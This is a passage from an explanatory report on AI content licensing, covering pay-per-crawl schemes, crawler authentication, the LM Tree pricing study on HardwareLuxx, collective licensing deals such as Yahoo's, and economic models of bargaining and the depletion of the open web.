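2. The server checks the crawler's identity and looks up the site's rule for it. If the rule is to charge, the server sends code 402 and a price instead of the page.
3. The crawler repeats the request and adds a header, a line of extra information, that agrees to pay.
4. The server sends the page with code 200.
5. Cloudflare handles the payment as the merchant of record, the company formally responsible for the sale.

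A crawler can also offer payment in its first request to avoid being refused first. For each crawler, the site owner chooses whether to allow free access, charge or block it. According to Cloudflare, the owner sets one flat price for the whole site, so a five-year-old press release costs the same as a newly published investigation.

Because any program can call itself GPTBot, a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth identifies crawlers by digital signatures. The crawler's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its website. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the server receiving the request checks the signature with the public key. A program without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. The proposal, which an IETF working group adopted in September 2026, covers only identity and leaves permission and price to other systems.

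### terms.txt and the cost of checking

Cloudflare's scheme works only for sites that use its network. Chowdhury, an independent researcher, designed terms.txt so that a site could sell pages from its own server. The owner publishes a file that resembles robots.txt but gives a rule for each part of the site and each purpose, such as search, training, archiving or answering a user's question. In Chowdhury's example, a search crawler reads ordinary articles free, a training crawler pays $0.002 for each one (or $20 for 10,000), and an AI agent pays $0.01 for each premium article.

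The crawler signs both its identity and its stated purpose, and each signature expires within five minutes. Each request also carries a one-time code, so nobody can copy a paid request and reuse it. After a sale, the server returns a signed receipt that records the crawler's operator, the page, the purpose and the terms. It also adds the receipt to a log in which each entry depends on the one before, so later tampering is easy to detect.

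Chowdhury tested a working version on one processor core. Checking a signature added 0.20 milliseconds to a request, and a complete paid request with a receipt added 0.65, which no user would notice in an answer that takes a second or more. Server load is a bigger concern, because the core could handle about 15,900 plain requests a second but only about 1,400 paid ones. That is still enough for most sites. Rejecting a forged signature takes less processing than serving a paid page, so an attacker gains little by sending fakes. However, the test ran on a single machine without encryption, and Chowdhury hasn't tried the system on real traffic.

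The design also lets a subscriber's AI agent read pages the subscriber has already paid for, without revealing the subscriber's name to the site. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an agent acting for a person should have the same access and obligations as that person. They reject charging every agent for every query, and would instead keep a free tier with speed limits and sell subscriptions measured by the amount of text an agent reads.

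This works well for subscription sites. It is less convincing for sites funded by advertising, because an agent with the same free access as a human visitor doesn't see the advertisements, so the site earns nothing from its visit.

### Crawlers that hide

A crawler's operator can try to avoid paying by leaving out the signature and making the crawler look like an ordinary browser. Under terms.txt, the server still sends the crawler any page that the site leaves open to unsigned visitors, but it refuses requests for protected pages and responds that a signature is required. A site could require signatures for every page, but that would shut out human readers, whose browsers don't sign their requests.

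Chowdhury accepts that the system can't force anyone to sign, and relies on rewards for honest crawlers, since only they can buy pages, use subscriptions and collect receipts. Those rewards matter to a large developer that wants to avoid lawsuits, but much less to a scraping company whose business is selling pages without permission.

Signatures don't stop an operator from lying about its crawler's purpose either. The operator can sign a request labelled "search" and then use the page for training. The site can only look for evidence afterwards, such as a "search" crawler that never sends visitors, and then withdraw the crawler's access. But the signature makes it harder for the operator to deny what it promised.

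Hidden crawling is a serious problem for anyone trying to sell access. Digiday reports that illicit scraping keeps spreading despite publishers' efforts to block it, citing data from TollBit, which helps sites detect and charge bots. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about scraping, but loses sales when crawlers get pages free.

### Who sets the price

The main intermediaries charge for different things:

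| Service | What the buyer pays for | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Each page a crawler fetches | The site |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Content that appears in results or answers | The AI company brings a payment model, and sites choose whether to join |
| TollBit | Each visit by a bot | The site |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Each use of the content | Unclear |
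| ProRata | Publishers share half the revenue of its AI search engine | ProRata |

A site that sets its own price can still sell nothing. Sharing revenue avoids negotiating prices, but half of a small company's revenue may be very little. ProRata's publishers, for example, have apparently not been paid.

Payout figures for the other services are hard to find. Brookings describes the products of Cloudflare, TollBit and Microsoft but gives none. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that John Boyden, who runs partnerships for a licensing collective, told publishers in April 2026 that AI compensation was "effectively zero" for most of them. Boyden was recruiting members at the time, but his remark fits the absence of small publishers from the known deals.

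### What should a page cost?

A site that joins a pay-per-crawl scheme has to set a price with almost no information to guide it, and it risks driving crawlers away if it charges too much or underselling its best work if it charges too little. In *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, Yale researchers Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026) present an algorithm called the LM Tree for finding better prices and test it on articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site.

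In the model, a crawler buys an article if the price is no higher than the article's value to the crawler. The site can see whether the crawler bought the article, but not how much the crawler valued it or which features made it valuable. A benchmark score may matter in a graphics card review but be irrelevant to a story about software, so no single rule covers the whole site.

The algorithm starts with two groups, long reviews and short news items, and tries a range of prices in each. For each price it estimates:

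revenue per request = price × share of crawlers that buy.

If 30% of crawlers accept a price of 10 cents, it brings in an average of 3 cents per request. If 60% accept a price of 4 cents, it brings in 2.4 cents, so the algorithm would choose 10 cents.

It then tries to split each group by giving a language model one sample of articles that sold at high prices and another of articles that sold at low prices, and asking how they differ. The comparison is noisy because crawlers also buy valuable articles when they are cheap, so the low-price sample contains some of them. The model proposes a rule, preferably based on whether a topic appears, or otherwise on a numerical cut-off. A second language model applies the rule to every article in the group.

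The algorithm tests prices again in the two new groups. It keeps the split only if the best prices differ, and may then divide the groups further, up to a set limit. Once the tree is finished, the site can look up an article's price without running a language model.

HardwareLuxx wasn't selling pages to crawlers, so the researchers had to invent the buyers. They counted how often AI crawlers had visited each of 8,939 articles and assumed that:

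value of an article = $0.004 × number of AI crawler visits.

The researchers chose $0.004 per visit so that the median article, with five visits, would be worth 2 cents. They created nine simulated requests per article, 80,451 in all, with small random differences in value. They trained the pricing algorithm on 7,210 articles and tested its prices on the other 1,729.

| Pricing method | Revenue on the test articles | Gain over one price |
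|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | $160 | – |
| Separate prices for reviews and news | $179 | 12% |
| Prices for the site's eight editorial categories | $189 | 18% |
| LM Tree | $264 | 65% |

The finished tree had only four prices. Reviews cost 14.8 cents if they mentioned high-end graphics cards and 8.1 cents otherwise. News cost 2.3 cents if it was about products worth at least $1,000 and 1.9 cents otherwise. These groups cut across the site's own categories, so the researchers think the language model identified distinctions that the editors' labels didn't capture.

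Some of the 65% gain may come from extra searching for prices, which a site could do without a language model. When the researchers used just two categories, the price for reviews came out at 26.3 cents. By their formula, a review needs 66 crawler visits to be worth that much, and the median review had 15. It would also be odd for two groups with best prices of 14.8 and 8.1 cents to have a best joint price of 26.3 cents. The simpler method probably produced a bad price, while the tree method repeated the search after each split and found better ones.

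A bigger problem is that crawler visits are a doubtful measure of what a developer would pay. Archer and colleagues argue, plausibly, that crawlers spend more effort on useful pages, but those visits were free, and a crawler may return to a page simply because many other pages link to it. Huawei's PetalBot also made about two-thirds of the requests from the five crawlers in the data, so the estimated values may reflect Huawei's crawling schedule more than what OpenAI or Anthropic wants.

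The researchers' second argument is that the visits vary between articles as real values probably do, partly by category but mostly for reasons that appear in the text. If so, the algorithm could still beat simple pricing even with the wrong dollar amounts. This supports the general finding that one price for a whole site, as Cloudflare offered at launch, earns less than the site could get, but it doesn't support any particular figure for the gain.

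The simulated buyers also have no alternative sources. A real developer could get the same benchmark results from a rival site, or run about 30 searches on Brave's index for the price of one top HardwareLuxx review. Only a few companies operate large crawlers, so one of them could deliberately refuse high prices until the algorithm lowered them.

Even so, the crawling data help in estimating how much money is involved. OpenAI's GPTBot made 168,370 requests to HardwareLuxx in 30 days. At the $0.002 per page in Chowdhury's example, those requests would have cost OpenAI $337, assuming it crawled as much when it had to pay. News made up 85% of GPTBot's requests, while reviews made up 73% of those from OpenAI's search crawler. A site could probably earn more by charging the two crawlers different prices, an option the researchers leave for later work.

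### From pages fetched to answers given

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was turning Pay Per Crawl, which charges by the page, into Pay Per Use, starting with experiments involving two AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because a chatbot may cite a page in thousands of answers after a single crawl, or in none after many.

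Ceramic pays a site when its content appears in Ceramic's search results. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations as 50% of crawls waste*, Ceramic also tells the site which queries led to its pages, which snippet appeared and how high it ranked. Publishers negotiating with OpenAI or Meta rarely get such information.

Payment by use rewards a site for the answers it improves, but gives the site less control than pay-per-crawl. A server that charges per crawl receives every request and can withhold the page until the crawler pays, whereas under pay-per-use the AI company already has the content and the site depends on the company to report how often it was used. Ceramic and You.com are also much smaller than the developers that do most of the crawling, so even if these experiments show that the accounting works, OpenAI or Google might not agree to it.

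This counting problem has led publishers to work on common standards. In February 2026, SPUR, a publishers' coalition, published an open letter calling on AI companies to use approved channels to reach valuable content. It has since proposed a standard for *telemetry*, the usage data that AI systems would report back. Seven publisher groups supported it before the EU–Canada summit in October and wanted political leaders to commit to monitoring how AI uses news, according to *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026).

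A shared format would let a publisher compare reports from different chatbots, but it wouldn't make the reports accurate. Chowdhury suggests checking them against the receipts from the site's server. If a chatbot cites a page that its operator never fetched openly, either the report is wrong or the operator got the page some other way. The check works less well when a developer keeps a copy of a page, because one receipt could then match many answers.

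### One licence for thousands of sites

Few small sites have time to set prices, join several marketplaces and check usage reports. Under a collective licence, one organisation does this work for them. The music industry has long used such licences. ASCAP, for example, collects royalties for songwriters.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which launched in September 2025, brought the idea to websites. The first of its two parts is a standard that lets a site add licence terms to its robots.txt file. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* lists options including free use, attribution, a subscription, payment per crawl and payment each time a model uses the content in an answer. Crawlers can ignore these terms as easily as any other line in robots.txt, though Boyden says Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver websites, have agreed to use the standard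 to check crawlers.

The second part is a non-profit collective that negotiates for its members. Joining is free, members can leave after a month, and they can still make their own deals. The collective keeps a percentage of the licence money to cover its costs, so it earns nothing until publishers do. It appeals to developers because they can sign one contract instead of 100,000, the number in Boyden's example.

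The collective's easy terms helped it recruit members such as Reddit, People Inc. and Ziff Davis, but they limit its bargaining power. A collective can threaten to withhold content only if its members are willing to withhold it. Reddit and People Inc. already sell content directly to the largest developers, so those developers have less need for the collective's licence.

In November 2026 the collective, now called the Internet Licensing Collective and representing more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners, announced Yahoo as its first customer. Yahoo will pay for content in Scout, its AI answer service. Scout has given more than 3 billion answers since it launched in early 2026 and is now part of Yahoo's main search engine, according to Editor and Publisher's *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026).

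Yahoo pays a blanket fee for everything in the collection, and the fee depends on revenue. Doug Leeds, the collective's co-founder, wouldn't disclose the amount, but he said the percentage rises with a licensee's revenue so that new companies can start cheaply (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

The collective then divides the money according to how much of the content the AI product used, whether the product retrieved the content, used it for grounding or displayed it, and whether it credited the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which checking a fact against a publisher's page might earn less than displaying detailed election results and crediting the Associated Press.

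A small site gets paid under the same rules as a large one, in proportion to its use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool for a year is $1 million and that all uses, after weighting, add up to 100 million points. A local newspaper with 5,000 points would receive:

$1,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = $50.

The payment is more than the newspaper would get without a deal, but not enough to pay for a reporter. Joining costs the newspaper almost nothing. The payment could grow if larger AI companies sign, though the money would then also be divided among more uses.

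Yahoo would have to pay the collective $15 million for Scout's first 3 billion answers to match even Brave's listed price of half a cent per search. Members would share that half a cent per answer, less the collective's costs. Scout probably doesn't use members' content in every answer, which would make a lower fee reasonable.

Yahoo is also an unusual first customer because it has supported RSL since the launch and is one of the publishers in the collective. It will presumably get some of its fee back if Scout uses Yahoo's articles. The deal shows that the collective can write a licence that the operator of an AI product will accept, but it is much weaker evidence that companies without a publishing business will pay.

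The collective's supporters expect far more. On the day of the Yahoo announcement, Mather Economics, which analyses publishers' finances, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Guaglione reports that the estimate combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue with a model of how training data improves AI systems. The figure is a guess at how much content contributes, and a developer that can legally get the content elsewhere has no reason to pay that much.

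### New gatekeepers

These services could leave publishers dependent on another set of powerful companies. In her Brookings commentary, Courtney Radsch compares them to the companies that once connected websites with advertisers. That market had many independent firms at first, but Google came to monopolise it illegally. Cloudflare is in an especially strong position because it blocks crawlers, decides which ones to trust and handles their payments for pages. Chowdhury similarly complains that existing systems let a site enforce a price only if it sends its traffic through a particular company.

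Cloudflare answers that nobody can sell pages that crawlers take for free. Cohen, a Cloudflare executive, said on *Episode 186* of The Rebooting Show that changing the default to blocking "was the only way for a market to develop", and that publishers decide what to do with their content. Both claims are partly right. Individual sites had asked crawlers to stay away for years without creating much of a market, and Cloudflare customers can change the settings, though few do.

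Leeds presents the Internet Licensing Collective as the alternative to what he calls "another black-box payment experiment", because content owners built it and its rules for dividing the money are meant to be transparent. Its non-profit status and short commitments make it harder for the collective to exploit its members, but they don't guarantee that a small newspaper will have as much influence over the rules as Reddit.

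An open standard such as terms.txt would let a site change suppliers or do without one. The site would still need to catch crawlers that don't identify themselves, and a company that monitors traffic across millions of sites can do this much better than a newspaper that monitors only its own site.

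## Economic models: who gains from a deal and what happens to the web

News Corp and OpenAI had no market price to guide them when they agreed on a reported $250 million, and most deals signed since are secret. Economists can work out what a licence should cost from what each side would do without one. They can also study how sites would react if AI answers kept replacing visits. Their models rely on simplified assumptions and mostly invented numbers, so they are better at showing the direction of an incentive than its strength.

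### What sets the price of a licence

Let *v* be what a licence adds for the developer over its best unlicensed alternative. Let *c* be what the licence costs the publisher, for example in subscribers who now get the news from a chatbot. At a price *p*, the developer gains v − p and the publisher gains p − c. A price that suits both exists only if v is higher than c. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they split the gain equally:

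v − p = p − c, so p = (v + c) ÷ 2.

Suppose a licence is worth $40 million to the developer and costs the publisher $10 million. If they split the gain equally, the price is $25 million and each side gains $15 million. Now suppose a court rules that the developer may use the publisher's public pages for free. The licence still brings paywalled articles and a faster feed, but it is worth only $12 million to the developer. The price falls to $11 million, and the publisher's gain falls to $1 million.

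The price could fall further. The publisher's cost, c, includes only the losses caused by signing. If the chatbot can summarise its articles without a deal, the publisher loses the same subscribers whether or not it signs. In that case c drops towards zero and the price towards $6 million, and nobody compensates the publisher for the lost subscribers.

The two quantities also tend to rise together. According to *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025), which studies firms that sell data to rivals, improving the data raises both its value to the buyer and the seller's loss from the sale. Complete articles are more useful to a chatbot than headlines, but they also make the chatbot more likely to replace the newspaper. For some newspapers c may be higher than v, and then no price suits both sides.

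Equal bargaining power is only a convenient assumption. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which deals with AI-generated music, uses the general version, in which the seller gets what it would have had without a deal plus a share β of the gain:

p = c + β(v − c).

When β is 0.2, the $25 million licence costs $16 million. The music paper also finds that both sides tend to prefer a fixed fee when it is hard to measure how much each work contributed. That fits training better than retrieval, where a developer can count each use.

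### Why one newspaper earns little alone

A valuable newspaper may still have a low v, because v measures only what the developer would lose without it. If ten papers report the same election result, a chatbot with access to nine of them gains little from the tenth. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) points out that Wikipedia is a free substitute for much factual content and that, even where some news is essential, not every publisher will be. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that open datasets such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, also hold down the price of commercial data.

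Suppose, for illustration, that losing any one of the ten papers costs a developer $1 million, losing all ten costs $100 million, and granting a licence costs each paper $500,000.

- Separately, each paper gets ($1 million + $0.5 million) ÷ 2 = $750,000.
- Together, they get ($100 million + $5 million) ÷ 2 = $52.5 million, or $5.25 million each.

Each paper earns seven times as much for the same journalism because the developer now risks losing all of them. This is the reasoning behind joint negotiation. In testimony to the US Senate, the economist Singer said arbitrators should price news by what publishers collectively contribute to the platforms' revenue, not by the number of links or clicks.

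But the boycott makes leaving very profitable. If nine papers hold out and the tenth can supply $80 million worth of news by itself, it can sell alone for about $40 million, far more than its share of the joint deal. The Internet Licensing Collective is exposed to this risk because its terms let members leave easily.

*Paying for News*, a working paper on what Google and Facebook owe US publishers, treats platforms and publishers as complements, which are worth more together than apart, and calls a 50% split of news-related revenue fair. On that basis, it estimates that Google owes $10 billion to $12 billion a year. But if the platform could earn most of that revenue without the news, splitting the gain from a deal equally would give publishers much less than splitting the revenue equally.

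Google's search engine also gives it an advantage in bargaining with publishers. Singh and Scott Morton (2025), in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, argue that Google illegally requires publishers to let its AI products use their content if they want to appear in its search index. Suppose AI use costs a publisher $10 million and disappearing from search costs it $30 million. Accepting then leaves the publisher $20 million better off than refusing, so c in the formula is *minus* $20 million, and the publisher will accept even if Google pays nothing. OpenAI cannot make a similar threat because it sends publishers few visitors.

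### When the developer names the price

Most people who write for the web never negotiate a deal. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models many small creators facing a single AI developer that announces its prices. In the model, each creator's work answers a question with some error. Part of the error is specific to the creator and shrinks with effort, and the rest is a bias shared with other creators, such as a convention that everybody copies.

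If the developer can take the work for free, creators in the economic model make no effort, since they have no other income. Strong copyright doesn't fix the problem, because a buyer with no competitors pays too little. Take a creator with no shared bias, for whom effort h costs kh²/2 and adds h to the value of the AI model. The total gain, h − kh²/2, is highest when h = 1/k. But to get effort h, the developer has to pay kh per unit, or kh² in all. It therefore maximises h − kh², which gives h = 1/(2k), half the effort that would be best overall.

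Creators who copy the conventions come closer to the ideal level of effort. In a large market made up entirely of them, effort is about 79% of the ideal. That ideal is low to begin with, because an imitator's extra work adds little that others haven't supplied. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". The name is slightly misleading, because original creators may still earn more than imitators, but they earn a smaller share of what their work is worth.

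The penalty depends on a single buyer and on creators who can't refuse as a group. It would shrink if several developers bid for the same writer, and News Corp has bargaining power that a freelance reviewer lacks. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and pays the original ones according to their contribution. They assume that the intermediary knows how original each creator is, which no real collective does. Yahoo's licence pays by use, so a routine story that answers a common question may well earn more than an original one.

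They also find a longer-run problem, the "curse of precision". As an AI model improves, creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. This similarity makes the next round of training worse, even if the developer keeps buying new human work.

### How the open web could run out

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) treats the *crawlable commons*, the part of the web that AI crawlers can still reach, like a fishery. The stock of pages renews itself, but many companies draw on it and none has to pay for its upkeep.

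The main quantity is the *extraction rate* e, the share of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visit back. An ordinary search engine has e = 0, and one that answers everything itself has e = 1. Sites differ in quality θ, which runs from 0 to 1. Each one compares two incomes:

- open to the crawler: r(1 − e)θ
- closed to the crawler: ωθ − κ

Here r is the income per unit of quality from full search traffic, ω is the income per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions, licences and a direct audience, and κ is the fixed cost of closing. Peyronnet's worked example sets r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3.

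With those numbers, the very best site (θ = 1) earns 0.5 if it stays open at e = 0.5 and 0.3 if it closes, so it stays. At e = 0.72 it earns 0.28 open and 0.30 closed, so it leaves. A site of quality 0.5 would earn 0.14 open and nothing closed, so it stays. In general, sites stay open up to a quality of:

κ ÷ (ω − r(1 − e)) = 0.3 ÷ (0.6 − 0.28) ≈ 0.94 at e = 0.72.

The best sites leave first because their alternatives are worth more, while closing costs them no more than it costs a bad site. The alternatives pay more per unit of quality from e = 0.40, but no site leaves until e reaches 0.70, when the difference is large enough to cover the cost of closing. An AI company watching only for blocked crawlers would therefore miss a long period when sites were losing income.

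Extraction damages the corpus in three ways. First, the best sites leave it. Second, open sites earn less and so produce less. Third, publishers switch to material that an AI answer can't replace for long, such as live data and ongoing news, so the average page loses its value sooner.

The corpus survives as long as new production outpaces decay. In the example, Peyronnet assumes that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each unit of income produces 1.2 units of new content, and that decay rises with the extraction rate e as 0.05 + 0.1e. At e = 0.70, renewal is 1.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.18 and decay is 0.12, so the corpus shrinks to a third of its maximum size and then holds steady. At about e = 0.738 the two rates are equal, and beyond that the corpus dies out. Until then, lowering the extraction rate brings pages back.

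"Dies out" here means that free crawling stops being a useful source for AI. The model doesn't predict that people will stop writing. A newspaper that puts up a paywall and licenses its archive leaves Peyronnet's corpus but keeps publishing.

### More engines take more

A single AI engine that cares about the long run would stop well short of the threshold, because it would be ruining its own supply. In the example it chooses e = 0.537. Adding competitors raises the rate:

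| Long-run engines sharing the web | Extraction rate | Sites still open | Open pages, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary search) | 0 | All | 92% |
| 1 | 0.537 | All | 63% |
| 2 | 0.615 | All | 52% |
| 5 | 0.690 | All | 36% |
| 6 to 17 | 0.70 | All | 33% |
| 50 | 0.724 | Quality up to 0.93 | 14% |

The engines free-ride on one another. Suppose one of five engines shortens its answers so that more people click through to websites. Only that engine disappoints its users, but the healthier web improves all five engines' answers, so it gets only a fifth of the benefit. All five face the same incentive, and together they get about a quarter less value from the web than a single engine would.

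These engines take future answers into account. An engine that optimizes only today's answers would raise extraction to at least 0.70, because below that point more extraction always improves the answers. By Peyronnet's formula, seven such engines would be enough to push extraction to 1 and destroy the corpus.

Users don't limit extraction either, although they have the most to lose. Peyronnet assumes that they always prefer a direct answer to a link, yet finds that the best extraction rate for them in the long run is no higher than the rate a patient single engine would choose. If users get any value from visiting sites, their best rate is usually lower. But no single user's clicks make a difference, so everyone takes the convenient answer. A company that tuned its product to measured user satisfaction would therefore keep seeing good results even after extraction had passed the threshold.

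This result raises a problem for the judge's remedy in the Google case, which aims to create more search competitors. But the model leaves out most of the benefits of competition, such as better products and more buyers bidding for licences. It also assumes that every engine gets an equal share of queries. Peyronnet notes that with unequal shares, concentration would matter more than the number of engines, so a dozen small rivals to one dominant company would change much less than the table suggests.

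### What the seven remedies change

Peyronnet lists seven ways to keep the corpus alive:

| Remedy | Who has to act | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed minimum of visits sent to sources | The AI engine | Lowers e |
| Answers that leave the full data behind a click | The AI engine | Lowers e |
| Paid crawling | Engine and publisher | Keeps better sites open, raising average quality |
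| Licences priced by the flow of new content | Engine and publisher | Raises production |
| A payment to each source an answer uses | Engine and publisher | Raises sites' income |
| Collective bargaining | Publishers | Raises publishers' bargaining power |
| A legally enforceable robots.txt | A regulator | Adds conditional access as a third choice |

Lowering e addresses all three kinds of damage, and an engine can start immediately without anyone's agreement. But when there are several engines, one that lowers e alone bears the loss while the others benefit. Payments don't remove that problem, since an engine that pays for crawling still has a reason to keep users from clicking. Peyronnet therefore treats paying for crawling and lowering e as measures that must be combined.

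The effect of a payment also depends on whether a site earns it by closing or by staying open. In the model, licence income counts as part of ω, which a site earns by closing. If better licences raised ω from 0.6 to 0.7, the best sites would start leaving at e = 0.60 instead of 0.70. A payment of 0.1 per unit of quality to sites that stay open would delay the first departures to e = 0.80. Bilateral deals can therefore empty the open web even while they support the publishers that sign them. Cheaper blocking has a similar effect. If tools like Cloudflare's cut κ from 0.3 to 0.1, departures would begin at e = 0.50. For this reason, Peyronnet wants an enforceable signal that lets a site set its terms, not just an easier way to block crawlers.

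Paying creators for training data can also weaken a platform's incentive to keep selling their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like the stock-photo site Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep the weaker photographer's pictures selling, or she will leave and take her data. If it shares the AI revenue, it can raise the price of human-made pictures until she sells none, and she will still stay to supply training data. The photographers and the market as a whole gain, but customers and the platform lose.

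OpenAI can't set the price of a newspaper subscription, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. The result fits Google better, because Google controls both the AI answer and the link below it. Google currently has some reason to keep sending visitors to publishers, since those that got none would lose nothing by blocking it. If Google paid them instead, they would tolerate far fewer visits.

### How far to trust the threshold

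The threshold of 0.738 depends on numbers that Peyronnet picked so that all three kinds of damage would appear before the corpus died, so it isn't a forecast. If each unit of income produced half as much content, the threshold would be 0.625, and the open web would die out before any site had closed. Nobody knows where the real web stands on this scale, because e combines lost visits, captured value and the pressure that publishers feel. For lost visits, Peyronnet cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries cut traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

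The model allows a site only two states, open or closed. Real sites can refuse a training crawler and admit a search crawler, charge by the page, or block every crawler except Google's. These options let a good site recover some income without closing completely, so the model probably exaggerates how abruptly the best sites close. Surveys of robots.txt find that prominent sites restrict crawlers more often than others, but most prominent sites haven't blocked all of them.

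The model also assumes that quality is a single number that every reader and every engine agrees on. Archer and colleagues argue that value depends on both the topic and the buyer. The value of financial news depends on speed, while a legal database is worth more to someone who needs the jurisdiction it covers. A developer training a general model might want specifications for the newest graphics card, while one building a shopping assistant might want comparisons of cheap ones. High quality also doesn't always bring in subscribers. A volunteer's guide to identifying mosses may be the best in the world and still have no commercial alternative to being open. If many of the pages AI systems need are like that, the departure of the most profitable sites does less harm than the model implies.

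The model's results depend most on the assumption that visits pay for production. Income that a site receives whether it is open or closed, such as donations, cancels out of the decision to close. The model also leaves this income out of production, so new content falls to zero at e = 1 by construction. But universities, governments, public broadcasters and companies documenting their own products would keep publishing without any clicks. Decay never exceeds 0.15 in the worked example, so if sources like these renewed the corpus at any rate above that, it would survive even full extraction. However, a web of government notices and product manuals would be a poor substitute for one with local reporters.

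The model's treatment of decay is also questionable. It applies the faster rate to old pages as well as new ones, but a 2015 explanation of photosynthesis doesn't become outdated any sooner when its publisher starts writing live blogs.

### Could AI improve what people contribute?

Gans (2024) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* The analysis starts with unpaid contributors to Stack Overflow, who want good answers to exist and get some satisfaction or reputation from writing them. But answering takes effort, and each contributor can wait and hope that someone else does it.

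Gans then adds an AI system that has learned from the site and handles the easy questions. The questions that still reach the site are harder, so a contributor who waits is less likely to see someone else answer. Contributors therefore have less reason to wait, and they take on questions they would previously have left alone.

For example, suppose the personal burden of answering a question ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A public answer is worth 1 to every contributor, answering adds a further burden of 0.2 after subtracting the satisfaction, and each round of waiting shrinks the benefit by 10%. Without AI, contributors answer questions with a personal burden of up to 0.18. If AI answers everything up to 0.10, contributors answer questions up to 0.24, so more questions get an answer overall. But people now answer only the questions between 0.10 and 0.24, a range of 0.14 instead of 0.18. In Gans's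 model, a site can lose a good part of its human posts while the answers become more valuable, so a fall in posting doesn't by itself show that the site is failing.

The result depends on Gans's assumption that AI takes the easy questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites after ChatGPT's release and found no change in the votes that posts received. If ChatGPT had removed mainly the weak posts, the average number of votes per post should have gone up. The finding counts against the assumption, though votes are only a rough measure of difficulty, since an easy question with a large audience can collect hundreds.

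Gans acknowledges two other ways the argument could fail. The model considers one question at a time, but a site that depends on advertising could lose so many visitors that it can't cover its fixed costs and closes, so no questions get answered there. Contributors may also lose motivation, because fewer people are there to admire their answers or because they dislike working unpaid for an AI company.

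The developer could then offer to pay for answers, but Gans finds that it would pay for too few. A higher fee encourages every contributor to answer, so each one expects somebody else to answer sooner and is again tempted to wait.

The two models reach different conclusions mostly because they describe different kinds of sites. As Peyronnet assumes, a newspaper loses money with every lost visit and can put up a paywall. Gans's example is a forum, where the experts can't put up a paywall and their effort depends on who else might answer. But someone still has to pay for the forum's servers and moderators, so Peyronnet's concern about visits applies there too.

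### Exclusive deals

A publisher can also sell to one developer and refuse the rest. In the earlier example, a licence is worth $40 million to a developer and costs the publisher $10 million. Suppose there are three such developers. If the publisher sells to all of them at $25 million each, it gains $45 million and each developer gains $15 million. The publisher and any one developer therefore gain $60 million between them, and an exclusive deal has to bring them more than that. Since the licence still costs the publisher $10 million, exclusivity is worthwhile only if it raises the content's value to that developer from $40 million to more than $70 million.

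Ordinary news is unlikely to make users switch chatbots, which helps explain why most known licences are non-exclusive. *Upstream competition and exclusive content provision in media markets* (Yoon, 2025) finds that exclusive contracts become more likely when the content is more valuable and the competing services are otherwise alike. Chatbots are becoming hard to tell apart, which points towards more exclusivity, but so far few publishers have content that would make users switch. A seller can also profit from threatening an exclusive deal without making one. According to *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022), fierce competition among buyers raises a seller's revenue because the seller can threaten each buyer with an exclusive sale to a rival.

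García warns that exclusive contracts are already building "data moats" around the largest AI companies, citing OpenAI's deals with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp. These are poor examples of exclusivity, because all three have also sold to other developers. But non-exclusive licences also shut out smaller companies if only four developers can afford them.

### Licence fees and small developers

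Peukert (2025) argues in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that licensing deals favour large companies. Negotiating, auditing and integrating a large licence costs about the same however many users the developer has. A flat fee of $50 million comes to 10 cents per user for a company with 500 million users and $50 per user for one with a million. Peukert expects this to leave fewer, larger AI companies and publishers, since small sites can't afford to negotiate either.

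He adds that a newcomer can't rely on old text alone, because data loses its value. In an experiment he worked on, personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit after a day and a half without new data on the reader's clicks. This is an extreme case, because click histories become outdated much faster than most articles, but it suggests that a newcomer would have to keep paying for news.

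Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that some big developers license content they could lawfully take for free because this raises their rivals' costs, a strategy they call "anticompetitive acquiescence". Each deal also helps publishers argue in court that a licensing market exists. Jing, in *Fears of "Anticompetitive Acquiescence" in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that content owners have little incentive to sue small companies with no money, so a precedent requiring licences would hardly affect those companies.

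Jing is probably right about very small companies, but their protection from lawsuits doesn't last. Thomson Reuters sued Ross while Ross was still a start-up, and a company that grows quickly soon has enough money to be worth suing. Until then, small developers that don't pay are free-riding on larger ones, whose fees help keep the newspapers in business. It is also hard to tell whether a developer signs a deal to raise its rivals' costs or for more ordinary reasons, since one that fears damages in the billions has good reason to sign even if its rivals pay nothing.

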